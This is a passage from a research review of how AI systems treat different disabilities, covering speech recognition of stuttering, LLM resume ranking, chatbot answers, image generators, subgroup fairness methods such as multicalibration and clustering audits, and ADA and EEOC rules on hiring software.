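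*Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) suggests how much the type of disfluency could matter for people who stutter, though it studied disfluencies in spontaneous speech, not stuttering itself. The software accurately transcribed 73% to 78% of interrupted or repeated phrases, but only 30% to 56% of interrupted or repeated words and parts of words. If the same holds for stuttering, someone who repeats whole phrases would get a much better transcript than someone who repeats the first sound of a word. But speakers with many word-level disfluencies did not consistently have the most errors overall, so other features of their speech also mattered.

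The scoring can also hide the problem. The Speech Accessibility Project's competition compared each transcript with two correct versions, one that kept repetitions and one that removed them, and used whichever gave fewer errors. This makes sense if the aim is to record what the speaker meant, but a low error rate is not evidence about the interview software's other measurements, such as the length of pauses. The competition's data included seven people who stuttered in very long sequences, and Zheng and colleagues gave no separate result for them.

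More targeted training may help. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned only on stuttered speech made fewer errors on both stuttered and fluent speech than one fine-tuned on both kinds together. This is encouraging because it suggests that serving people who stutter need not make the software worse for everyone else.

### Ranking job applicants

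In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank two copies of one CV for a research job. One copy had four extra items related to disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. The researchers varied the disability and ran each comparison ten times. They then repeated the test with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to avoid ableism and follow the principles of disability justice.

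The CV with extra achievements was stronger, so an unbiased system should have ranked it first every time. The table shows how often that happened.

| Disability named in the CV | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability", no type given | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blind | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Deaf | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
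| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All | 15 of 60 (25%) | 37 of 60 (62%) |

GPT-4's average of 25% was low enough to reveal a problem, but the average was less useful for judging the fix. Although the instructions raised it to 62%, the gap between the best and worst results grew from 50 points to 80, and the CV mentioning depression did no better than before. A developer who tested the new version only with the word "disability" would have seen a perfect score.

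Ten trials are very few, so the order of the conditions could change if someone repeated the test. The exact 95% intervals for GPT-4's true rate overlap, running from 0% to 31% for autism and from 19% to 81% for blindness. GPT-4 also ranked one CV above the other in three of ten trials when the two were identical. The contrast between deafness and depression in the last column is harder to attribute to chance.

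GPT-4's explanations also varied with the disability. They described the autistic candidate as having less leadership experience, even though that candidate's CV listed an extra leadership award. They presented the depression-related items as signs of "personal challenges" that might detract from technical work.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the newer studies have not repeated this ranking test by disability type. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) ran one of the largest tests, with about 102,000 comparisons across 16 occupations and five models. In each comparison, a model chose among three otherwise identical candidates who had answered the question about disability with yes, no, or "I do not want to answer". All five models favoured the candidate who answered no. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined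 to answer over the one who answered yes, while GPT-4o mini did the reverse.

The question followed the wording that Meta, Google and Amazon use on their application forms, where a single "yes" covers diabetes, epilepsy, depression, deafness and many other conditions. The test is therefore realistic, but it doesn't measure differences between conditions. The researchers could have tested 20 conditions about 5,000 times each without running more comparisons.

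In a third study, *ABLEIST* (2025), Phutane, Jung and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss an applicant. Some applicants were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and the researchers also varied gender, nationality and caste. They used another model to detect eight kinds of harm, after checking its labels against their own. One is "one-size-fits-all ableism", which means assuming that everyone with a particular disability has the same traits or needs.

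At least one kind of harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled applicants, compared with 43.3% of those about applicants with no stated identity. The rate was close to 100% for all three disabilities, but the average hid differences in the kind of harm. The models tended to portray blind applicants' competence as dependent on assistive technology, and to credit autistic applicants with extraordinary concentration or error-free code. An employer would need a different instruction for each disability to correct these conversations.

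Neither result shows whom the models would hire, because the conversations did not involve ranking applicants. The prompts also mentioned the applicant's disability prominently, which may have led the models to discuss it more than they would when reading an ordinary CV.

Evidence from a real hiring tool is more reassuring. Glazko and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 400,000 people who took an online hiring assessment. It compared people who had used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with everyone else, and found that the developers' methods for preventing unequal results worked. The researchers used accommodation requests to break down results by disability type without asking people about disability, but this covered only those three conditions and only people who had requested accommodations.

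### Answers from chatbots

The widest comparison of disabilities comes from *AccessEval*, the set of paired questions described earlier. It tested 21 language models on 234 neutral questions, such as how parents can support their children's education, and on nine disability versions of each. It then counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the neutral one. One program rated the tone of the words, and a separate language model judged quality, including accuracy and completeness.

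| Type of disability | Worse tone | Worse quality |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 67.4% | 42.2% |
| Mobility | 61.6% | 42.1% |
| Speech | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 55.7% | 36.2% |
| Neurological | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| Vision | 51.5% | 37.0% |
| Genetic and developmental | 51.4% | 41.1% |
| Learning | 49.3% | 37.1% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 43.7% | 37.2% |
| Average of the nine | 55.1% | 40.3% |

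The percentages show how often an answer was worse, not by how much. If tone varied at random, up to half of the disability versions would still score worse than their neutral partners. The 67.4% for hearing is well above that, but the 43.7% for mental health is not evidence of a worse tone. The average of 55.1% therefore suggests a mild problem across all disabilities, when the problem may be mostly with hearing, mobility and speech.

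Tone is also a crude measure. The program adds up scores for individual words, so an answer that repeats a phrase like "hearing loss" could count as gloomy even if its advice is good.

The quality results are closer together, with a spread of about 11 points, so here the average is a fair summary. The choice of model mattered more. Phi-3.5-mini gave a worse answer to 23% of the disability questions, and the smallest Qwen model did so for 57%. Larger models generally lost less quality, but their tone was no better.

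Some of the mistakes are specific to a disability. Llama 3.1 recommended screen readers to deaf people and captions to blind people, and suggested wheelchair access in answers about visual impairment. In effect, the model gave advice for disability in general, and the more information it had about one impairment, the more its advice could harm people with another. *AccessEval* does not include chronic illness as a separate type of disability.

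Filters for abusive text can flag harmless sentences and miss condescending ones. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier findings that language software often classified harmless sentences as negative or toxic because they mentioned a disability. When Phutane and colleagues ran four widely used filters on their hiring conversations, the filters flagged almost nothing, although the conversations were full of condescension. A filter can, for example, block someone who writes about their own depression and let through a polite remark that a blind teacher couldn't manage a classroom.

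### Who decides what is ableist

These results depend on people's judgements of what counts as harm, which differ. Three researchers in Phutane and colleagues' study first labelled the same 20 conversations independently. Their agreement was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines, and by the third round agreement had reached 0.71. The later figure shows that people can learn to apply the same rules, but the first better indicates how much their judgements differed before they had agreed on any.

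The three raters were researchers, not a panel of disabled raters, though four experts with lived experience of disability had earlier helped refine the definitions. Models tend to rate ableist remarks as less harmful than disabled people do, but that comparison averages the ratings of disabled people. Neither *ABLEIST* nor *AccessEval* reports how much raters with different disabilities disagree.

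Such disagreement could matter a great deal when a majority vote decides the label. Suppose ten disabled people judge a remark about a deaf person's voice, and only the one deaf rater finds it insulting. The remark would be labelled harmless, and a model trained on that label would learn that it is acceptable. Researchers could avoid this by publishing each rater's judgement with their type of disability, if the raters agree to share it.

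### Pictures of disabled people

For several years, image generators asked for a picture of a disabled person almost always showed a wheelchair. *Disability Representations* (2024) reported that, in three of the generators it tested, 98% to 100% of pictures of "a disabled man" or "a disabled woman" included one.

Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, analyzed 119,680 images from 17 image generators, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI. Their prompts described a person as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute, or mentioned no impairment. Software sorted the images into ten clusters by appearance, and wheelchairs dominated two of them.

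The figures imply that those two clusters contained about 73% of the images of a "disabled" person and 81% of those of a "mobility impaired" person. The share was only about 15% for "impaired", which means nearly the same as "disabled", and 10% or less for blind, deaf, deafblind and mute people. The average over all seven descriptions is about a quarter, far from the figure for any of the main ones.

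In the generated images, deaf people often looked like people with no impairment. Lichtenberg and colleagues treat this as confusion, but a single picture of this kind may be accurate, since deafness is usually invisible unless someone is signing or wearing a hearing device. The problem is more serious in a collection, such as the illustrations for a website, where the word "disabled" will produce wheelchair users and hardly ever a deaf person.

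The disability named in the prompt also affected the age and sex of the people shown. Compared with prompts that mentioned no impairment, older white women appeared 19.6 times as often in images of mobility impairment, 3.2 times as often for deafness, and slightly less often for "mute". The average was 8.2 times as often.

An automatic check would not have caught the stereotypes. Developers often score images by how well they match their prompts, and the clusters full of wheelchairs and blindfolds scored highest. Choosing images by that score would make them even more alike.

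Tian and colleagues compared two older image generators, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3. They used each one to make 300 pictures of people with anxiety disorders, depression or bipolar disorder, and 300 of people who were blind, deaf or mobility impaired. They then used software to assess the overall mood of the pictures.

| Share of pictures with a negative mood | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 |
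|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 99.3% | 88.0% |
| Physical and sensory disabilities | 34.3% | 62.7% |
| Average | 66.8% | 75.3% |
| Gap | 65.0 points | 25.3 points |

DALL·E 3 has the smaller gap, mostly because its pictures of blind, deaf and mobility-impaired people are gloomier. Its average is worse, yet it would score better on a fairness test based on the gap. Pictures of depression may reasonably look sad, but almost never showing people with depression in any other mood is still stereotyping.

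The mood scores are uncertain. When three people compared pictures of mental disorders from the two generators, they chose DALL·E 3's as more negative 66 times out of 93, the opposite of the software's result. All three were members of the general public, and the researchers did not ask whether they were disabled.

Both image studies left out conditions that are hard to see. Lichtenberg and colleagues excluded cognitive and intellectual disabilities, even though cognitive disability is the most common kind among American adults by the figures they cite. Tian and colleagues excluded chronic illness. None of these studies of speech, hiring, chatbots or images gave a separate result for any group that includes the man with diabetes in the interview example. Yet chronic illness was the main disability of almost a quarter of the people in Hall and colleagues' 2022 survey.

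## Can finer groups, or groups found by algorithm, solve the problem?

A single figure for disabled people can hide a badly treated subgroup. Testing smaller groups could reveal it, but a tester can divide people in countless ways, and most of the resulting groups are tiny. Computer scientists have proposed searching through groups automatically, discovering groups in the data, or doing without groups altogether. Hardly any of their experiments compare people with different disabilities, so this section tries each method on the invented employer from earlier, whose software selected only 5 of 20 qualified applicants with a speech impairment.

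### Subgroup fairness

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine software that selects every Black man and every white woman and rejects every Black woman and every white man. If these four groups are the same size, the software selects half of each race and half of each sex, so it passes a test that compares selection rates by race and another that compares them by sex.

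One remedy is to require fairness for every subgroup in a large collection, such as all the groups a tester can form by combining race, sex, age and type of disability. The collection needs limits because the people a system misjudged also form a group, and no imperfect system could treat that group fairly.

For each subgroup, the tester calculates

share of the population × |overall rate − subgroup's rate|

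and the software passes if the result never exceeds a chosen tolerance. For true positive rates, only people who deserve the favourable decision count towards the share. All 1,000 applicants in the example are qualified, and the software selects 795 of them, or 79.5%.

| Subgroup | Share | Rate | Gap from 79.5% | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 0.80 | 80% | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Chronic illness | 0.12 | 85% | 0.055 | 0.007 |
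| Deaf | 0.06 | 80% | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| Speech impairment | 0.02 | 25% | 0.545 | 0.011 |

At the overall rate, about 16 of the 20 people with a speech impairment would have got through, so they lost about 11 places out of 1,000, which is the 0.011 in the last column. A tolerance of 0.02 lets a subgroup lose up to 20 places, so the software passes. It would still pass if it rejected all 20 people, because the product would be only 0.016. A subgroup whose share of the whole group is smaller than the tolerance can never cause a failure, however badly the software treats it.

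Kearns and colleagues know this, and argue that a test has to ignore very small groups because nobody can estimate their rates reliably. The employer could lower the tolerance to 0.01, which would catch the problem here, but a strict tolerance creates false alarms for large groups. If someone split the 1,000 applicants in half at random, the halves would have about a 12% chance of differing enough to fail the test. An auditor that searches thousands of subgroups has many more chances to find a difference that is due to chance.

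The same condition can guide training. Kearns and colleagues set up a game between a learner, which builds a model with as few errors as possible, and an auditor, which looks for the subgroup with the largest product. The learner then builds another model, with a penalty for unfairness to the subgroups found so far, and the auditor searches again. The final system picks one of the models from all the rounds at random for each decision. On a dataset about crime in American communities, this roughly equalised false positive rates across a huge collection of groups defined by 18 attributes, with some loss of accuracy.

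They also prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can always find the mistreated subgroup. A computer can still check a short list of impairments one by one, so this limit matters more when the auditor searches complicated combinations. The groups found that way may also be hard to understand. The experiment defined groups by a weighted sum of attributes, and *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) describes such groups as much less interpretable than plain combinations like "deaf women over 50". An employer who learns that the software fails people with a high weighted sum of age, sex and six disability answers would struggle to know what to repair.

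The auditor can also search only the attributes in the data, so if a form had one box for disability, the audit would not distinguish people with speech impairments from other disabled people.

### Multicalibration

Some software produces a probability instead of a decision, such as a 40% chance that an applicant will do well. These scores are calibrated if about 40% of the people who score 0.4 do well, and likewise for every other score. Scores can be calibrated for a whole group and still be seriously wrong for some of its members. For example, a model could give everyone in the group the group's average, which would be calibrated but would underrate the members most likely to do well.

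Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, ask for calibration within every group in a large collection, which they call multicalibration. Let *C* be the collection, *S* a group in it, and *S*ᵥ the members of *S* who receive the score *v*. If *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s true probability of doing well, the condition is

|average of *p*ᵢ over *S*ᵥ − *v*| ≤ α, for every *S* in *C* and every score *v*

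where α is a small tolerance. The formal definition allows exceptions for very small sets *S*ᵥ.

Suppose 100 applicants score 0.4 and 40 of them would do the job well, so the scores are right on average. But 20 of the 100 stutter, and 16 of those would do well, compared with 24 of the other 80. The scores of those who stutter are too low by 0.4. If people who stutter are one of the groups in *C*, the algorithm finds this error and corrects it by moving the 20 people to 0.8 and the other 80 to 0.3. It then searches again until it finds no more such errors.

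The corrected scores are also more accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration sacrifices almost no accuracy, which is not true of rules that force groups to have equal rates. In their example, a company predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so making the two groups' error rates equal could distort the predictions. Multicalibration instead requires the company to predict well within each group.

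The guarantee covers only groups that a simple enough calculation can pick out from the data the model holds. These groups need not involve sensitive attributes. If the data record pause lengths and repeated sounds, the algorithm could correct the scores of people with many of both, and so help some people who stutter even if the data don't record that they stutter. But if the data contain only a tick for "disabled" and a transcript too garbled to be useful, nothing distinguishes the woman who stutters from an applicant who prepared badly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may offer no meaningful guarantee when the attributes are too limited.

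It also takes recorded outcomes as correct, so it would preserve any bias in managers' past ratings.

The collection excludes groups below a minimum size, and lowering the minimum takes much more data. In the guarantee that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, covering groups as small as 2% of the population instead of 20% takes about 32 times as many examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how the data requirement grows as the permitted error, ε, shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs roughly 1/ε² examples, while multicalibration needs roughly 1/ε³ if the number of groups can grow as the error shrinks. For an error of 0.01, that means on the order of ten thousand examples for ordinary calibration and a million for multicalibration, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

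With a fixed number of groups, the requirement returns to 1/ε², but the paper's simple method for this case treats every combination of groups separately, and six yes-or-no disability questions produce up to 64 combinations. The paper also weights each group's error by its share of the population, as Kearns and colleagues do, so the weighted error for a group that makes up 2% of the population can never exceed 0.02.

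Those results describe the worst case. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) tested the method on predictions used to choose among options and found that it needed far less data than the theory required. In the same experiments, noisy estimates from small samples could trigger corrections when there was little to correct. For a subgroup of four applicants, the algorithm might well correct a difference that arose by chance.

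### Training for the worst-off without labels

Developers often have no disability labels. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model that fails completely for 2% of people loses at most two percentage points of average accuracy. Some methods that don't need labels instead assume that a badly served group exists and train the model to work well for whichever group that might be.

The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes several of these methods. One repeatedly searches for the mix of training examples on which the model would do worst, then trains on that mix. Another is designed to improve the worst result among all groups above a minimum size. A third trains several reference models and gives extra weight to the examples that most of them get wrong.

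In the example, the software wrongly rejected 205 of the 1,000 qualified applicants. Fifteen of the 205 had a speech impairment. A method that concentrated on these errors would give people with a speech impairment about 7% of the weight, which is better than the 2% they get in ordinary training. But the software may have rejected the other 190 for unrelated reasons, and the method cannot identify which errors share a cause.

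According to the survey, improving the worst result doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between known groups, though some studies have found that it does. Methods meant to improve the worst result may also fail to do so. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) compared a plain neural network with several fairness methods, including a new one that infers hidden groups. In one comparison, the worst-served group had an average squared error of 0.0047 with the plain network, 0.0049 with the new method and 0.0055 or 0.0056 with three older ones. The new method clearly beat the older ones, but the plain network did slightly better than all of them. The ranking could easily differ on another task.

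### Clustering to find groups

A tester can also group people by what the software did to them and then look at who they are. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simple formula that the Dutch education agency used from 2012 to 2023 to decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home. The formula used students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. It contributed to discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, for which the government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

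The tool starts with all the students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which results vary most and splits it in two, grouping together students with similar characteristics, until further splits would make the clusters too small. Holstege and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data to check that the differences were real, and adjusted for the number of comparisons. Without these precautions, clustering can easily produce apparent bias where there is none.

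They ran it on 214,599 students from 2014 and got three clusters.

| Students | Share of all students | Classified as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 26.3% | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | 57.4% | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | 16.3% | 50% | 41% |

Students in the last cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The tool had no data on migration background, yet students with a migration background were heavily over-represented in that cluster.

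This is encouraging evidence, but the case was easy. The clustering used the same three characteristics as the formula, so it mostly had to rediscover which combinations the formula scored highly. The agency knew for only 3,179 students whether the grant was justified, so Holstege and colleagues clustered by risk classification rather than by error. They could link the clusters to migration background only because the national statistics office supplied figures for each combination of characteristics. Without those figures, an auditor would have seen only that the formula gave young vocational students high risk scores.

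Small group sizes are again a problem for disability. The smallest minimum cluster size that Holstege and colleagues considered was 5,000 students, nearly 3% of the data they clustered. An employer with 1,000 applicants could not use such a minimum. Even in the Dutch data, a subgroup of 2% would have been too small to form its own cluster if its members had been spread evenly across the country's students.

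Clustering could still help the employer. If it found that low scores went together with long pauses and broken transcripts, the employer would learn what to fix without asking anyone about a diagnosis. Hospitals may benefit similarly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that automated subgroup discovery systematically exposed gaps in the performance of medical imaging models, both where the researchers had planted the problem and in real data where they did not already know the subgroups.

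### The dispute over discovered categories

The Dutch tool looked for people whom an algorithm had treated badly. A more ambitious idea is to replace the official categories with groups found by an algorithm. Benthall and Haynes (2018) proposed this for race in *Racial categories in machine learning*. They argued that a system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality, but one that uses racial labels strengthens categories that exist to rank people.

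Benthall and Haynes proposed looking for segregation directly. A developer would collect data on appearance, class and ancestry, add them up for each neighbourhood, and find the combination of features that differs most between neighbourhoods. A cut-off on that combination would then divide people into two groups, which they call "race-like", and these would replace race in a fairness test. The groups could change as segregation changed, and might reveal discrimination that no official category covers. Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested such a system, and they acknowledged that the groups might not match any recognisable racial category.

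In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) agreed with much of the diagnosis but called replacing race a "grave error". Race is a social invention, but people act on it, so a measure that leaves it out fails to address the problem. A category derived from housing segregation might also mean little in a study of courts or hiring, where race works differently. And people would probably interpret the new groups as races, as many customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results.

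Both arguments apply to disability. Grouping people by how they speak, move or respond could reveal barriers that no diagnosis describes. But an audit that used only those groups would miss a recruiter who rejects everyone who discloses epilepsy, because that recruiter reacts to the word "epilepsy". Hanna and colleagues seem right that new groups should not replace existing categories, and Benthall and Haynes seem right that finding new groups is valuable. The Dutch audit needed both, since the tool found the cluster and the official categories showed why it mattered.

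Disability adds a further risk, because an algorithm that groups people by speech or movement may in effect infer a health condition they chose not to disclose. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* cites a warning by Trewin and others that acting on AI-inferred disability is an "ethical minefield".

### Partial membership and functional need

All these methods put each person either in a group or outside it. A statistical model called the grade of membership model instead lets a person belong partly to several groups. *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data* (Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard, 2007) applies it to a long-running survey of Americans aged 65 and over. The survey asked about 16 everyday activities, from eating and dressing to cooking and managing money.

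The model assumes a number of typical profiles, each with its own probability of difficulty for every activity. Each person has a set of membership scores, *g*, that add up to 1. If λₖⱼ is the probability that someone wholly in profile *k* has difficulty with activity *j*, a person's own probability is

*g*₁λ₁ⱼ + *g*₂λ₂ⱼ + … + *g*ₖλₖⱼ

Like the pooled rate, this is an average, but it is taken across the profiles one person belongs to. In one profile, people had a 92% chance of difficulty getting about outside and almost no chance of difficulty with money. In another, the chances were 70% and 62%. Someone who belonged half to each would have an 81% chance of difficulty getting about outside and a 31% chance of difficulty with money.

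Erosheva and colleagues found that eight profiles fitted best, together with a separate group of about 15% who had no difficulties. Without the separate group, different statistical criteria favoured seven to ten profiles, so the number is partly a matter of choice. Their estimates imply that most people belonged almost entirely to one profile, as the researchers had expected. Partial membership may therefore matter for only a minority, although that minority would include people with several impairments.

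A fairness tester could use the scores as weights, so that someone with a score of 0.7 in a profile counted as 0.7 of a person in that profile's selection rate. Erosheva and colleagues weren't testing software, and their data wouldn't suit the interview example, because the survey covered older people living at home and its closest question to speech or hearing was about using the telephone.

Their profiles describe what people have difficulty doing rather than their conditions. *Dimension-Grouped Mixed Membership Models for Multivariate Categorical Data* (2021) used the same survey and a model that grouped the activities as well. The model grouped travelling with getting about outside because both need a lot of mobility, and put basic self-care activities that need little mobility in another group. These groups cut across the standard lists that health researchers use. Categories based on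 what a task demands may therefore be better than the traditional ones, at least for judging who can do the task.

Labels by functional need are similar to the form described earlier, on which applicants say which parts of the process they could not do. They reveal less than a diagnosis does, and they can make groups larger, because deaf applicants and applicants with a speech impairment might both need typed answers. But a larger group can hide differences again. If all 80 of these applicants needed typed answers, the software would have selected 53 of them, or 66%, which just passes the four-fifths rule. The labels also depend on the process, so if the employer replaces the interview with a written questionnaire, "needs typed answers" no longer applies to anyone, and the employer can't compare the results with last year's.

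### Treating people as individuals

Individual fairness drops groups and requires software to treat similar people similarly. In one version, the difference between two people's chances of selection cannot exceed the distance between them on an agreed measure. Trewin noted that somebody has to choose that measure. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest the difference between the two people's true probabilities of success, but an employer who knew those probabilities would not need the software. Under another version, a less qualified person must never have a better chance than a more qualified one. Kearns and colleagues point out that this requires strong assumptions about how qualifications relate to the data. That relation breaks down for someone whose speech the software garbles.

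The employer could still apply the principle in a small test. A fluent speaker and a person who stutters would give the same answers, and the employer would check whether their scores differ. This would need no group statistics, but it would cover only the people who took part.

Personalisation changes the system to suit each person. The best evidence comes from speech recognition, where tuning software to one voice has substantially reduced errors. In hiring, the equivalent would be to let each applicant choose captions, typed answers or extra time without giving a reason. No experiment appears to have compared this approach with group-based corrections for disabled applicants. It avoids the need to define a group, but it depends on the employer offering the right options and on applicants believing that their choice won't count against them.

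Equal treatment within a bad process also has limited value. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) describes a hypothetical job platform that fairly divides invitations to take an application test between disabled and non-disabled people. The platform meets its fairness target even if many disabled people can't reasonably take the test. This is close to Bennett and Keyes's concern that fairness scores leave the purpose of a tool unquestioned.

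### Asking the people affected

Testers who don't know which groups matter can ask people. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, compared the groups that researchers usually test with those that people mention in interviews. They first reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 67% used sex as a group, 64% used race or ethnicity, and none used disability. Ten studies compared patients by clinical features, a few of them by conditions such as diabetes or Parkinson's disease, so some researchers had covered parts of disability without treating it as a category.

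They then studied three tools at Stanford's hospital system by talking to 28 patients, clinicians and developers, eight of them in focus groups. The participants named 11 groups who might be at risk:

- The first tool predicts which laboratory tests a patient can skip. Clinicians worried about people on dialysis, whose results fluctuate, and people taking blood thinners, who may need monitoring even when their results look stable.
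- For the second, which looks for a rare heart condition in electrocardiograms, a developer mentioned young Black athletes, whose normal readings can resemble the disease.
- The third predicts who will return to hospital soon after discharge. Participants named people with limited English and people without stable housing, and a developer said earlier versions had worked less well for patients with diabetes or mental health problems.

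Limited English had not appeared in any of the 73 studies. Most of these groups are also specific to one tool, and crossing race with sex would not reveal them. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a similar case, a breast cancer screening system that performed equally well across race, ethnicity and age but worse for some kinds of image and tumour.

The interviews produced concerns, not measurements, so most of the 11 groups may turn out to have no problem. All three tools came from one institution, and the researchers did not recruit anyone on the basis of disability. A person who stutters would probably have spotted the interview software's fault within minutes, but a panel without one might never have raised it. Interviews can therefore miss small groups too, because somebody decides whom to invite. Still, one well-chosen person can be enough to reveal a barrier, whereas calculating a useful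 selection rate always takes more people.

### The case for and against splitting

Statistical power is a good reason to keep the broad category. Suppose the software selected 70% of every disability subgroup and 80% of everyone else. For all 200 disabled applicants, the 10-point gap would be nearly three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), which is good evidence that the gap is real. For the 20 people with a speech impairment, the gap would be about the same size as its standard error, so a tester could easily dismiss it. An auditor who looked only at small groups might clear software that put disabled applicants in every subgroup at a disadvantage.

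Testing the broad category is better at detecting moderate discrimination that affects everyone in it, while testing narrow categories is better at detecting severe discrimination that affects a few, so neither test can replace the other.

Splitting has a stronger case when the label goes into the model, because of the overgeneralisation that Wang warns about. Pfohl and colleagues compared models with and without subgroup information on real data. Where subgroup membership carried information that the other inputs lacked, only the models that included it were calibrated for the subgroups. They didn't study types of disability, but the result suggests that a finer label can correct errors that a broad one leaves in place. This requires enough examples of each type for the model to learn from.

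Disabled people can campaign as a single group and still want separate figures for subgroups, as Native Hawaiians and some Southeast Asian groups wanted within the category "Asian". But separate figures can weaken a coalition if officials use them to argue that only some members deserve help, as some Chinese American organisations feared. Disability organisations also have reason to be wary, because disabled people have ranked each other by respectability.

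Loss of privacy is the hardest problem to avoid. If an employer asked the six census questions, the 200 disabled applicants could fall into as many as 63 combinations of answers, with an average of about three people in each. Colleagues could recognise some of them even without names.

The Dutch audit suggests one way to reduce the risk. The auditors never saw any student's migration background. The statistics office, which already held the data, matched it with the agency's records in a secure setting and released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten and with groups of fewer than ten left out. A trusted body could do the same with disability data from many employers that use the same software. Under those rules, the employer with 20 applicants who have a speech impairment could get a figure for them, but a firm with four would get nothing unless its applicants were combined with those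 of other firms.

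## What does anti-discrimination law require when every disability is different?

American disability law protects individuals regardless of how disabled people fare as a group. If software rejects a qualified applicant because of her stutter, she may have a claim even if it treated every other disabled applicant well. Laws on race and sex discrimination also protect individuals, but claimants usually need group statistics to show that a practice caused unintended harm.

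### Who counts as disabled under the Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) dates from 1990, but its current definition of disability comes from the *ADA Amendments Act of 2008*. A person is disabled under the law if they meet any one of the definition's three parts.

| Part of the definition | Example | Is the person entitled to accommodation? |
|---|---|---|
| A physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity | A woman whose stutter makes speaking slow and effortful | Yes |
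| A record of such an impairment | A man who recovered from cancer years ago | Yes, if he still needs it |
| Being regarded as having an impairment | An applicant whose recruiter wrongly believes she has epilepsy | No |

These people may have nothing in common physically, and the last one may have no impairment at all. The part of the definition that covers her is close to Howard and Aas's account, because it depends on what other people assume. It leaves out impairments that are both minor and likely to last six months or less. She has no right to accommodation because her problem is the recruiter's belief, which changing the test would not fix.

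Congress rewrote the definition of disability because the Supreme Court had narrowed it. In 1999 the Court held that twin sisters whom an airline had rejected as pilots because of their eyesight were not disabled, since glasses corrected their vision. In 2002 it ruled that, to count as a disability, an impairment had to prevent or severely restrict activities central to most people's daily lives.

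The 2008 act rejected both rulings. When deciding whether someone is disabled, courts must now ignore the benefits of medication, hearing aids and assistive technology, so they consider how diabetes would affect a man if he took no insulin. Ordinary glasses are an exception, so most short-sighted people still don't count as disabled in law. But an employer who tests applicants' eyesight without their glasses must show that the test is related to the job.

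The act also deleted the phrase "a discrete and insular minority", which activists valued for its link with civil rights and which the encyclopedia entry *Disability* still quotes. Notes to the federal code on govinfo, the government's document site, show that Congress struck out the whole finding that contained it. According to a Senate explanation, also on govinfo, Congress did so because the Supreme Court had treated this finding, and another that put the number of disabled Americans at 43 million, as limits on whom the law protected.

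Congress moved some way from Hahn's view of disabled people as a distinct minority towards Zola's view that disability has no sharp boundary. It told courts to read the definition broadly and to focus on whether the employer had met its obligations. Protection is still not universal, because a claimant must fit one of the definition's three parts.

### Tests that screen people out

The ADA forbids selection criteria that exclude, or are likely to exclude, a disabled person or a class of disabled people, so a claim can rest on the exclusion of one person. The employer can defend the criterion by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and that no reasonable accommodation would allow the person to meet it. A separate defence covers criteria based on safety.

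The ADA also covers tests taken by people whose impairment affects their senses, hands or speech. The results must reflect the skill the test claims to measure, not the impairment, unless the job requires the impaired skill. An employer could test for fluent speech when hiring a radio announcer, but would find the same test much harder to justify when hiring an accountant.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applied these rules to hiring software in May 2022. The EEOC's *The ADA and AI* (2022) describes three ways in which software can screen someone out:

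- It can measure the person inaccurately. One of the EEOC's examples is almost the invented interview software: a program judges problem-solving from speech patterns, and an applicant with a speech impediment gets a low score.
- It can ignore special circumstances, as when a chatbot rejects everyone with a long gap in their work history, including a person who stopped working for medical treatment.
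- It can prevent the person from taking part, as when a memory test takes the form of a video game and the applicant is blind.

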